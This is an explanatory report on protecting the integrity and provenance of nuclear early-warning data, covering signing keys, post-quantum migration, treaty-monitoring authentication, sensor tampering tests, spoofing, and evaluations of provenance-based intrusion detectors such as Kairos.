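An intruder with the radar's private key can sign any data, and no verifier can distinguish it from data the radar signed. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers do not have private keys, although it acknowledges that they may try to steal them. That assumption is reasonable for a consumer standard, but a military system faces intelligence services with the money and patience to try to steal the keys.

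In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, which passed Microsoft's checks and let them read email at the US State Department and other organisations. State Department staff discovered the intrusion through a form of anomaly detection: their monitoring flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The case comes from commercial email, but it is a good argument for using both defences, because the signature check could not have caught a forgery made with a real key.

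Good key management reduces the risk from stolen keys. A tamper-resistant chip can create the private key and sign with it without ever releasing it. If each radar has its own key, one stolen key compromises only one radar. Operators can also replace keys regularly and rehearse emergency replacements. C2PA points out that a verifier built for a fixed group of sources can be set to trust only the certificate authorities for those sources. This approach suits early-warning networks well because they have few sensors, all known to their owners.

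When operators discover that a signing key has been stolen, they revoke its certificate, and verifiers stop accepting new signatures from it. Older signatures are harder to judge. If investigators know the theft happened on 1 June, signatures that an independent authority timestamped in May remain good evidence. If they cannot date the theft, everything the key ever signed becomes doubtful.

Signing does not stop an insider who has permission to use the key. An officer who deliberately reclassifies a missile as debris would leave a valid signature on the change, and a chip that protects the key from copying would not prevent this. Requiring a second officer to sign would help against one dishonest person but add some delay. The log would show which officers' keys were used, which might deter them, but a later investigation would come too late to correct the warning.

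### When the algorithm might fail

Most older signature schemes depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as factoring large numbers. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve these problems and break all the public-key cryptography then in common use. A forger could then calculate a radar's private key from its public key, without physical access to the radar.

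Governments are therefore moving to quantum-resistant, or "post-quantum", signatures. The main US standard, ML-DSA, relies on mathematical problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). New commercial equipment for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that cannot run them are due to be removed by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. National security systems include military command and control, so early-warning systems are very probably covered.

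How long a signature must resist forgery depends on its use. A signature on a live radar track has to hold for perhaps half an hour, while one on an archived track may have to hold for decades if engineers later use the archive to train software. The hardest case is the signature that a satellite's computer checks before accepting new software, because nobody can visit the satellite to replace a chip. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December 2026 NSA told operators to give priority to software signatures and built-in hardware keys, because updating them after purchase may be difficult or impossible.

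A log can protect old records even if their signature algorithm fails. Known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken older signature algorithms. If several command posts kept the log's root from 2026, a forger in 2040 could produce a convincing signature dated 2026 but could not add the forged record to the 2026 log.

In December 2026, the urgency came from tests of AI models as well as from quantum computers. In a joint statement that month, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company's researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the problem is mathematical, patching software would not fix it. The companies wrote that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected and that there is no immediate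 threat to the public. They brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The statement names no algorithms. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, added only that the discovery was new, "valid" and related to algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The affected algorithms might make signatures, encrypt messages or both. An operator of an older warning system therefore cannot tell whether its signature scheme is still safe.

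Two official American statements on 2 December seemed to conflict. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* notes that NSA called the combination of AI discoveries and quantum computing a "significant threat", while in a joint statement NSA and two other US government bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances. Both can be true if the danger is limited for now to a few capable attackers and very sensitive targets, which would include early-warning systems. The press connected NSA's announcement with papers on lattices that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that the government was referring to the undisclosed weaknesses, which are unrelated to those papers.

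The lattice papers concern the mathematics behind ML-DSA. They describe a new quantum attack, but 21 independent cryptographers judged that it falls far short of breaking the standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the parameter sizes the standard uses, the attack would need far more computing power than earlier attacks that were already impractical.

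HAWK, another proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, did worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken it after it had passed two rounds of expert review. Keyfactor, a security company, notes that HAWK has since left the competition to become a standard. HAWK was not protecting any real systems, but its failure is still a reason to treat the strength of any algorithm as an assumption that could change within a few months.

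Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the 21 cryptographers recommended continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. Combining schemes also protects against faulty software, which may be the more immediate danger. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines past failures in software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, and discusses signing each message with both an older elliptic-curve scheme and a new one. If the recipient requires both signatures to be valid, a forger has to defeat both schemes, but a bug in either one can block a genuine warning.

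### Old equipment and slow links

A radar built decades ago may be unable to sign its data. Engineers could attach a signing device to its output, but the provenance record would then begin at that device. Data corrupted or altered inside the radar, or in the cable between the two, would still receive a valid signature. The device would still be worth adding because it would protect the data on the long journey from the radar site to the command post. The record should state that the device, not the radar, signed the data.

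Quantum-resistant signatures are also large. An ML-DSA-87 signature, the version on NSA's list, takes 4,627 bytes, while a common elliptic-curve signature takes 96. Modern computers calculate these signatures quickly, so the delay comes mostly from transmission. On a link that carries 2,400 bits a second, the larger signature would take about 15 seconds to send and the smaller one about a third of a second. Adding 15 seconds to every update would be a serious loss when the president may have only a few minutes. On a modern link the difference would hardly matter, but the speeds of the real links are not public.

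One solution is to collect many track updates in a hash tree and sign only the root. The updates then share the overhead of one signature, although the first has to wait for the last before it can be signed. Another is to have a group of stations share a secret key, which allows much shorter authentication codes. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, expects more use of such group keys because ML-DSA is too large for very constrained radio systems. However, group keys weaken provenance. Any station with the key could have produced the code, so the code proves that a message came from the group but not which member sent it.

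Getting a timestamp from an independent authority and checking certificates can also add delay, because both usually require a network connection. C2PA lets users sign offline and do both later. A warning system could do the same, relying on the radar's own clock until the independent timestamp arrived.

### Rejecting or flagging unsigned data

Sometimes a warning centre would receive data with no valid record. C2PA does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely, and a failed disk or a broken link could have the same effect. The officer would not know whether the cause was an attack, a fault or an old radar. C2PA suggests that if part of a file's history is missing, people can still trust the file based on its latest signer. That is too lenient for warning data, because the latest signer may not know what happened to the data earlier.

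For training data, NSA and its partners recommend aborting training and auditing the database if it fails its certificate check. An officer who may be looking at an incoming missile cannot apply the same strict rule to a warning, because the response cannot be delayed the way training can.

Rejecting every report without a valid signature would keep out stray test data like that of November 1979, but it would also discard warnings of a real attack if the radar's certificate had expired. Forging a signature is very hard, but an adversary could invalidate one by changing a single bit, and the receiving computer would then discard a real track. Flagging these reports instead of rejecting them avoids both problems, but it relies on officers to notice the flag and know what to do about it. If harmless faults produced flags every day, officers would soon learn to ignore them.

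A sensible compromise would keep unsigned data visible but limit its effect. It could appear on a separate display, stay out of the combined estimate, and not count towards dual phenomenology. Officers would telephone the radar site to confirm the data. They should treat a missing signature differently from an invalid one. They might expect unsigned data from a station that has switched to old backup equipment, but an invalid signature from a station that was working normally a minute earlier is a reason to suspect tampering.

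This compromise would work best in peacetime. In a war, several stations might lose their signing equipment at once, and excluding them all could leave commanders with only satellite data. Commanders would need to decide in advance who may relax the rule and on what evidence, because an adversary could try to create an emergency to get it relaxed. They would also have to apply the rule carefully to data that suggests there is no attack. If the direct sensor feeds of November 1979 had been unsigned and the computers had rejected them, officers would have lost their evidence that no missiles were coming.

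## Can a sensor prove that it measured what it reports?

A signed provenance record contains no evidence of what happened before the first signature, when someone could have opened the sensor, altered its software or put something misleading in front of it. No public document describes how armed forces protect early-warning sensors against these attacks. The best public evidence on such protection comes from nuclear-test monitoring, whose sensors stand on the territory of the governments they monitor.

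### Two governments and one seismometer

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked for years at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on a problem that any verified test ban would raise. One government, the monitor, wants to put a seismometer on the territory of another, the host, to record ground vibrations from explosions. The monitor suspects that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one that shows no explosion, while the host suspects that the monitor will invent an explosion or hide stolen secrets in the transmissions. Encrypting the data would prevent the host from tampering unnoticed, but the host could then no longer read what leaves its territory.

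Signing readable data removes that objection, but anyone who holds the key can forge records. If the monitor built the signing unit, it might have kept a copy of the key and could forge evidence of a test, so the host could dismiss a genuine record as a forgery. If the host controls the key, it can forge a record that shows no test.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, the host, the monitor and a neutral government could each install a signing unit in the station and accept only records that carry all three signatures. Neither the host nor the monitor could then forge a record to hide or fake an explosion, because each lacks the other two keys. A forgery would need all three governments to cooperate,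 so an outside arbiter can accept the record as evidence.

Simmons concluded that "a complete technical solution is in hand", but he assumed that a suitable measuring system already existed and that the data could be manipulated only by forging, modifying or resending it. A host can also muffle an explosion without tampering with the data. Detonating a bomb in a large underground cavity can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, and all three units would correctly sign the weak reading.

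Most early-warning sensors belong to the government that relies on them, so Simmons's problem arises mainly when governments share data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging early-warning data, but never opened it. Simmons's scheme could have assured each side that nobody had forged the other's readings, but not that the other side was sharing all of them.

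Governments that share warning data may also want to limit who can verify it. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* discusses this for on-site test-ban inspections, using signatures that only chosen parties can check, such as the inspectors' organisation and the inspected country. Allies could use the same technique to prevent outsiders from verifying the origin of a leaked radar track.

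### Signing data at remote stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna uses a simpler arrangement on a much larger scale. Its International Monitoring System detects possible nuclear explosions with seismometers, underwater microphones and detectors of very low-frequency sound, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

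Sandia's engineers worked on the security design in the 1990s. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures for a system with many member governments. With a shared secret key, every government able to check the data could also forge it. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos added recommendations for signed commands, tamper protection for the sensors, short-term storage of data at each station, and shared control of the keys by several parties.

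Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the resulting system. A seismic station divides its continuous recording into short frames and signs each one. A security token at the station generates the private key, and the operator sends only the public key to the certificate authority. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the member states' data centres then check the signatures. The Vienna centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. The CTBTO can apply this strict rule because a nuclear test leaves other traces and analysts have time to look for them.

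Signatures also protect commands sent to the station. During calibration, for example, a station can feed its seismometer a known artificial signal. Someone who could forge a calibration command might mask a real event or create a misleading record, so the station has to authenticate the command before carrying it out. The same protection would suit early-warning sensors, given that in March 1980 an operator set a switch incorrectly and sent test data into the American system as real.

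The hardest part of the design was deciding whom to trust about which key belonged to which station. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one international organisation handled this in the early 2000s. They do not name it, but the details closely match CTBTO. A team at the station watches the device generate its keys and sends the public key to a management centre in a message that the observers sign. A minimum number of authorised operators there must approve the request before the certificate authority issues a certificate. The organisation had considered splitting the authority's own key mathematically among several countries, but it settled for this approval rule because nobody had a practical way to split the key with the signature scheme its members preferred.

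This arrangement prevents one dishonest official from certifying a false station, but the host could still interfere with the sensor before its data are signed. Crawford and Chadwick write that the designers wanted to sign the data as close to the source as possible, but found this impractical for some detectors deep underground or under the sea. In those cases, only physical protection secures the cable between the detector and the signing device.

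That protection consists mainly of locked vaults and cabinets with intrusion switches. When someone opens a door, the switch changes a status value in the station's signed data, which staff in Vienna can see. But maintenance crews open the same doors. CTBTO gave more than 130 stations remote or on-site maintenance and technical support in 2025. Crawford and Chadwick explain that staff compare each intrusion alert with published maintenance plans, which would not help if the maintenance crew were the intruders.

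### How well the network works

Stations regularly sign their data, but outsiders cannot establish how many do it correctly. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* describes a signature in the data flow from every station, and in April 2026 the organisation held a course to teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates. However, slides from CTBTO (2024) list failure to meet authentication requirements among the reasons for upgrading infrasound stations, so some stations probably did not meet them. The annual report gives the number of certified stations but not the number whose signatures pass verification.

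Progress was slow at first. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, four or five years into their project, between a quarter and a third of sites were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but users found the procedures cumbersome, and there were complaints about the computing power needed to check a continuous stream of signatures from many stations. Many staff had trouble understanding public-key cryptography, and those who did not understand it tended to think the effort excessive. Crawford and Chadwick thought human and technical errors might become a bigger threat than malicious attacks.

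The stations' physical condition and security now look weaker than their cryptography. CTBTO acknowledges that it has postponed replacing equipment and cannot do so indefinitely. Host governments must pay for the upkeep of the auxiliary seismic stations, including their physical security, and some developing countries have struggled to do so. A station in that position might be poorly guarded even if its signing key is sound.

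Data also goes missing for ordinary reasons. The communications network was available 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, below its target of 99.5 percent, mostly because of long power cuts and site maintenance. That is equivalent to about 12 days of downtime per link, so a host that wanted to hide something could claim a power cut.

Analysts suspected something similar in August 2019. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site on 8 August, four Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped transmitting, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). At least one had resumed by 20 August. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told DW that the stations had probably kept recording but not sent the results. Nobody has proved that Russia withheld the data deliberately.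 The stations' signatures were irrelevant either way, because a signature protects only the data a station sends.

The silence was at least noticeable, because those stations had been expected to report. Early-warning sensors could make their outages noticeable too by sending signed messages at fixed intervals, even when they detect nothing. Otherwise, a command post could take silence from a disconnected radar to mean that the sky is empty. NORAD's line-test messages of 1980 served the same purpose for the communication links.

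### Checking the device itself

The oldest check on a sensor is a tamper-evident seal. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors leave equipment in locked cabinets at power plants and rely on tags, seals and video cameras to reveal whether anyone has opened the cabinets. An active seal runs light through a loop of optical fibre around the lid and records any interruption. Seals work well against casual interference, but a government with custody of the equipment for weeks has time to study the seal and practise defeating copies of it.

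Attestation checks a device's software. As the device starts, a protected chip records the hash of each program before it runs. A verifier then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number, so an intruder cannot reuse an old response. If the hashes match those of approved software and the chip itself is sound, the device loaded that software.

Attestation covers only the software that the chip measures, usually at start-up, and an intruder who takes over a running program may leave those hashes unchanged. A changed setting can also make approved software load a different library, which a hash of the main program would not reveal. Attestation also provides no evidence about the lens, antenna or crystal that makes the measurement.

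Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, tried to test the whole device at once. They consider a future treaty under which inspectors measure the radiation from nuclear warheads to confirm that the warheads are real. The host country would want to examine the inspectors' detector beforehand, in case it was dangerous or could record secrets, and could tamper with it then. The researchers assume that the host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

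Before handing over the detector, the inspector runs it through a long series of randomly chosen settings, keeps the series secret and records the results. Once the host has returned it, the inspector repeats the series with the same settings and compares the two sets of results. Because radioactive decay is random, even an untouched detector will not give identical results, so the comparison has to allow for chance. Each measurement is a spectrum, which sorts the detected gamma rays by energy into *J* = 1,024 channels. If channel *j* held *p* counts in the first run and *p′* in the second, the difference score for that pair of spectra is

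χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*p* − *p′*)² / (*p* + *p′*), summed over all channels.

The denominator is the variation expected from chance, so two runs of an untouched detector should score about 1. A channel with 400 counts in one run and 440 in the other contributes 40²/840, or about 1.9. The inspector raises an alarm if any pair of spectra scores above a chosen threshold.

The team tested this on a real sodium iodide detector with a weak caesium source, taking 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. They then simulated two kinds of tampering. Both altered a software library but not the analysis program, so a hash of that program would still match.

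| Tampering | What it changed | Alarm threshold | Alarms in 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by time | Added about 10 percent to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m., to hide a warhead with a tenth of its material missing | 2 | 38 |
| Triggered by counts | Added or removed counts to bring every total close to the expected one | 4 | 70 |

The untouched detector raised no alarms in the first test and one in the second, which a start-up fault may have caused. Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the second threshold because the detector's response drifted, probably with temperature, even though they ran both tests in the same place within a few hours. A warning radar in Greenland would face much larger changes between tests.

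The results are encouraging for the treaty inspection, but the method would be weaker for early warning. The inspector knows when the warhead measurement will take place and can include that time in the random series. About a third of the test times fell inside the attack window, so 100 tests were almost certain to catch it. If an attacker had set the software to misbehave during one hour of the year, 100 tests at random times would have had about a 1 percent chance of hitting that hour.

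A trigger can also depend on what the sensor detects. Vavrek and colleagues concede that a test with caesium would miss tampering that activated only in the presence of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The early-warning equivalent would be software altered to malfunction only during a large missile attack. Operators can check an infrared satellite against the test launches and space launches that happen every year, but they cannot test it against a real attack. They could feed simulated data to its processors, but this would bypass the detector and might make the sensor unavailable for real warning during the test.

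### An implant that imitates a sensor

All these checks compare a device with an earlier, trusted version of itself, so they fail if the device was already malicious when the operator first accepted it. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) examines this possibility for small satellites, whose builders often buy components from outside suppliers without seeing the source code.

The experiment took place entirely in a NASA simulator that runs the agency's open-source flight software. The malicious component had an ordinary function but could also impersonate the star tracker, a camera that determines the satellite's orientation from the positions of stars. After lying dormant for a long time, it switched off the real star tracker and sent false orientation data once a second in the correct format, without triggering a warning from the ordinary checks.

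| What the operators could check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Tests before launch | No errors, because the component was still dormant |
| Live display | Valid star tracker messages at the usual rate |
| Star tracker's status | Switched on, although the real one was off |
| Command log | Only commands from the ground, not the internal one that switched off the tracker |
| Data archive | The false readings, stored as star tracker data |

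The cause was the satellite's internal message system, which identified senders by a label and accepted messages from any component that used the right one. If the satellite had signed its data just before transmission, the ground station would have received false readings with valid signatures.

False orientation data could cause a warning satellite to misplace a launch. From geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a pointing error of a hundredth of a degree moves the apparent position of a launch directly below by some six kilometres. An error of one degree would move it by more than 600 kilometres, perhaps into another country. However, SBIRS satellites are expensive and purpose-built, and their builders presumably inspect components more thoroughly than a university satellite team can. Vanlyssel and colleagues did not test flight hardware and know of no confirmed case of such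 an attack in orbit. The attack they describe requires access to a supplier and detailed knowledge of the satellite's messages.

They propose several defences but did not test any. Giving each component its own key would prevent one component from impersonating another, although a malicious star tracker could still sign its own false readings. Attestation of each component would catch software that someone replaced after approval, but it would miss this implant if the malicious code was already in the version the operator approved, because the hash would match. Provenance records for parts and software might help investigators trace the supplier, or lead a builder to reject a component with an unexplained gap in its history.

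The proposals that rely least on the supplier check the sensor's data against other information. Software could compare the reported orientation with the known orbit or with other sensors, and the satellite could be programmed not to take drastic action based on a single instrument. A warning satellite could also check its orientation against stars and coastlines in its own infrared images, as long as the implant did not control those images too.

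### Valid signatures on misleading data

A genuine device with an uncompromised key can still sign something it should not. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera so news organisations could confirm that a photograph came from the camera. Within weeks, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could include a picture with no credentials, and the camera would sign the result as its own photograph. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

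The designers had let the camera sign a claim about an image's origin without making sure that every part of the image had come through the lens. Nobody had stolen a key or broken an algorithm. The remedy, revoking the certificates, also cast doubt on genuine photographs.

The same mistake could occur with warning radars, because many can generate simulated targets for training and tests. In March 1980, a new American radar's computer treated one of these as a real object. If a modern radar signed every track its computer produced, it could sign a simulated track, and the signature would appear to certify a real echo. To prevent this, engineers could sign the raw echoes separately, or have the receiver sign only data from the antenna.

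Satellite navigation has a different weakness. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite as

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time).

A navigation satellite's message contains the sending time and the satellite's position. Europe's Galileo system, whose message authentication service became operational in July 2025, protects this information with short codes backed by a digital signature. But the satellite cannot authenticate the arrival time, because the receiver measures it. If an adversary captures the genuine signal and rebroadcasts it ten microseconds late, the message will pass every cryptographic check, and the receiver will calculate a distance to the satellite that is three kilometres too long.

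Rejecting old messages does not help much against such a short delay, because a limit of a few seconds is hundreds of thousands of times too long. Receivers need other evidence, such as readings from an independent clock, a motion sensor or an antenna that can detect whether all the signals arrive from one direction. Engineers are also developing authentication for the ranging signal itself, which makes some forgeries harder but does not fully prevent a live relay.

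False satellite-navigation signals are probably only a modest danger to a fixed warning radar. The radar's position is already known, so the signals could affect only its clock. A warhead travels about seven kilometres a second, so a one-millisecond clock error would misplace it by about seven metres. A one-second error would misplace it by about seven kilometres, but a good local clock should expose a jump of that size. Ships and aircraft that carry sensors are more vulnerable because they may depend on satellite navigation for their position as well as the time.

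### Decoys and other deceptive scenes

Even if engineers solved all these problems, an adversary could still arrange for the sensor to measure something misleading.

Nuclear-test monitoring deals with this problem through geophysical analysis rather than signatures. In the monitoring system Sandia describes, which uses both, analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of other stations. To hide a test, the host country would have to muffle it for every seismometer. If a seismometer records an explosion that may or may not be nuclear, radioactive gas in the air may later show that it was. The gas can take days to reach a station, and some underground tests release too little to detect.

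A missile can release lightweight decoy balloons alongside its warhead, and in the vacuum of space they all follow the same kind of path regardless of their weight. A radar could measure each object accurately and sign every track, but the tracks would not show which object was the warhead. This is a serious problem for a missile defence system, which must choose what to intercept within minutes.

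Decoys matter less to a leader who needs to know whether an attack is under way, because satellites would already have detected the real missile that carried them. They could still make a small attack look large. Officers could limit that error by comparing the number of objects with the number of launches, since each type of missile has a limited payload. The atmosphere provides more direct evidence by slowing balloon decoys more than the warhead, but only in about the last minute of flight.

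A real rocket with a harmless payload is harder to judge than a cloud of balloons. An infrared satellite would detect its plume and a radar would track a solid object, so the rocket would correctly satisfy even the dual phenomenology rule. Evidence from elsewhere can help, as it probably did with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russian satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields.

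## Can activity logs reveal tampering inside the processing computers?

Even if every sensor works correctly, an intruder in a warning centre could change the data while computers filter and combine it. Signing each computer's output would not expose the change, because the computer would sign the altered output too. A log of the computer's internal activity might expose it. An operating system can record each time a process (a running program) reads a file, writes to one or uses a network connection. These records form a provenance graph, which *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) defines as a map of processes, files and connections, with an arrow for each interaction between them. A model trained on graphs of normal operation can then flag unusual interactions.

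This method combines both defences, because the graph is a provenance record and the model is an anomaly detector. No public source describes its use in a warning centre. The evidence for it comes from office computers, servers and cloud machines.

### How Kairos detects an intrusion

Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2024) built Kairos, a detector that raises alarms and reconstructs the attack behind them. Kairos tracks nine kinds of action. A process can start, close or clone a process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send or receive data over a network connection. Kairos turns each object's name or address into 16 numbers, chosen so that files in the same folder get similar values. Another 100 numbers summarise what the object has done before.

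When a process acts on an object, a neural network uses the history of both, and of the objects around them, to predict which of the nine actions it will be. The error is

error = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the network gave to the action that actually occurred. Suppose a fusion program reads a track file every second. The network might give "read" a probability of 0.95, for an error of 0.05. If a maintenance program that had only ever read that file now wrote to it, *p* might be 0.001 and the error 6.9.

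One large error is weak evidence of tampering, because computers that haven't been tampered with also behave unusually at times. Kairos therefore divides time into 15-minute windows and marks an object as suspicious only if it is rare in normal operation and took part in an action whose error was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. Kairos measures rarity as ln(*N*/(*n* + 1)), where *N* is the number of windows and *n* is the number that contain the object. With 1,000 windows, the score is 0 for an object that appears in 999 of them and 6.9 for one that has never appeared.

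Kairos then links windows that share a suspicious object and multiplies their scores. Three linked windows with scores of 3 would have a combined score of 27, which might pass the alarm threshold even if no single window did. This helps catch an intruder who acts briefly and then waits for hours or days. Kairos then groups closely connected high-error actions and draws each group as a small graph for an analyst to inspect.

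### The results on DARPA's data

Most of the test data came from Transparent Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. FKIE-CAD's *DARPA TC3* traces the best-known dataset to the third of five exercises, an eight-day event in 2018. In these exercises, one team attacked a simulated company network that also carried ordinary web browsing and email, while other teams recorded activity on the machines.

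In one attack, the intruder took control of a web browser, installed programs with administrator privileges, and days later used the mail program to scan the network. The log held 32.4 million actions, of which about 3,100 belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced the log to a graph of 20 objects and about 30 actions that closely matched DARPA's account of the attack. It missed the browser's connections to two malicious addresses because browsers contact outside addresses all the time.

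Across seven DARPA datasets, Kairos flagged all 59 windows that contained attack activity and 36 of the 2,376 that did not, so about 38 percent of the flagged windows were false alarms. The 59 attack windows came from only nine attack scenarios, which makes the perfect detection record weaker evidence than if each window had come from a separate attack.

Cheng and colleagues also published adjusted scores. In one dataset they reclassified all nine false alarms as correct, because the processes involved might still have been under the attacker's control. An operator would probably want to know about such processes. But the researchers decided this after seeing the alarms, so the unadjusted figures are safer to rely on.

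### What later evaluations found

Researchers who re-ran Kairos and similar systems in 2025 and 2026 judged them much less favorably. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight systems, including Kairos, for *Sometimes Simpler is Better* and judged them "not viable for practical deployment". A small neural network matched the best of them on five of seven DARPA datasets. It used only the text attached to each object, such as file paths, commands and network addresses, and did not use the wider graph.

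Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler method in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They listed the program names and paths that appeared in training and flagged every process not on the list. On all four DARPA datasets they used, this method achieved a better balance between catching malicious processes and avoiding false alarms than any of the learned models at their chosen thresholds. Those models did not include Kairos. The list was still not a good detector, because only 0.3 to 43 percent of its alarms were correct, depending on the dataset.

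Part of the disagreement with the earlier results concerns what counts as a correct alarm. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that earlier evaluations labelled thousands of objects in a dataset as malicious, often because they were near an attack, while a manual check found between 41 and 123 malicious objects. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, report that a detector called ThreaTrace scored 94 percent precision when alarms near a malicious object counted as correct. Only seven of its 994 alarms were on objects that its own creators had labelled malicious.

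Moon and colleagues also tested a version of Kairos that ranked individual objects by suspicion. On average, at most about one of the 100 top-ranked objects was malicious. To find at least one object from every attack, an analyst would have had to check 46 objects in one dataset and 8,804 in another. This test is harder than the original, which scored 15-minute windows, but an analyst needs to know which object to examine to find the intruder.

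The results also depend heavily on settings. Bilot and Pasquier found that performance could vary greatly between runs with identical settings. Many detectors set their alarm threshold at the highest score in a period of normal activity. If that period contains *V* objects and later activity contains *T* harmless objects of the same kind, the expected number of false alarms is

*T*/(*V* + 1).

Among 100,000 harmless objects, a threshold based on 99,999 objects would produce about one false alarm, and a threshold based on 999 would produce about 100. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, using a smaller set of normal data to set the threshold raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464 with the same model.

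The DARPA data has weaknesses. Liu, Inam and colleagues tested Kairos and three other detectors in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (2025) and found that both harmless and malicious behaviour were too easy to identify, because the background activity was artificial and the attacks were conspicuous. Guerra and colleagues found that one dataset had gaps of up to 8.5 days and recorded the starting command for only 3 percent of processes. The data is also old. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that some of the recorded machines ran Ubuntu 12.04, an operating system from 2012.

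*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing five detectors on machines belonging to a technology company's customers. The tests included two real intrusions, one to mine cryptocurrency and one to steal information. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a malicious object above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Mining attack | Information theft |
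|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Magic | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Orthrus | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| NodLink | 0.92 | 0.94 |

NodLink did well because it looks for unusual text in commands, and the mining attack used encoded commands that were rare on that machine. Xiao and colleagues scored Kairos on individual objects, without its linked windows, so it might have done better if used as designed. Even so, these results are a better guide to real intrusions than the DARPA scores.

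### What the detectors take for granted

Kairos depends on a trustworthy log. Cheng and colleagues assume that the operating system, the logging software and Kairos itself are intact, and they exclude attacks on hardware. An intruder who controls the operating system could write false entries or block true ones. As with sensor data, signing the log would not reveal entries that were false when written. Sending each entry immediately to a separate computer would help more, because the intruder could not erase the record of the original break-in.

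Kairos also relies on the assumption that no intruder was present during training. In the information theft case, the intruder was already present when logging began. NodLink still found about 11 of the 12 malicious processes, probably because malicious activity was a small part of the training data. But one favourable case does not show that contaminated training data is safe, and the other four detectors did poorly.

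When clean data from a different machine replaced the contaminated data, Kairos flagged all 16 malicious objects but also 95 percent of the harmless ones. This suggests that a warning centre should record normal activity on an exact duplicate of the live system, built from trusted parts. The idea is feasible, since NORAD built something similar for its test centre, but a duplicate would also contain any malicious code already in the approved software.

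Intruders can also hide by imitating normal activity. This tactic consistently evaded several detectors in a related study listed in the US government's record of *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*.

### Would warning computers be easier to monitor?

False alarms would probably be rarer on a warning computer than on an office computer, although none of these studies tested a warning computer. A warning computer presumably runs a few approved programs that do the same things all day, while an office computer runs whatever its user opens. Xiao and colleagues found that new activity was a major cause of false alarms. In DARPA's 2018 data, over 96 percent of processes had few log entries that were unfamiliar from training (less than a fifth). On a real customer's machine, only about 65 percent of processes were below that level, and about 20 percent were entirely unfamiliar.

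The regularity that makes DARPA's data unrealistic for an office might therefore make it more realistic for a warning centre. *GRASP* (2026) similarly defends the data's repetitive activity as representative of central infrastructure and of computers that control physical equipment. This argument supports using the data but does not test whether detectors work on such machines.

If a warning computer runs only a few programs, checking them against an approved list may catch much of what a neural network would. Operators could also block all other programs from running. A learned model would then be worth adding only if it could catch an approved program that misbehaves. The table gives some likely results, inferred from what Kairos records.

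| Change inside the warning centre | What the activity log would show | Would a detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new program alters track files | An unfamiliar process writing to those files | Very likely |
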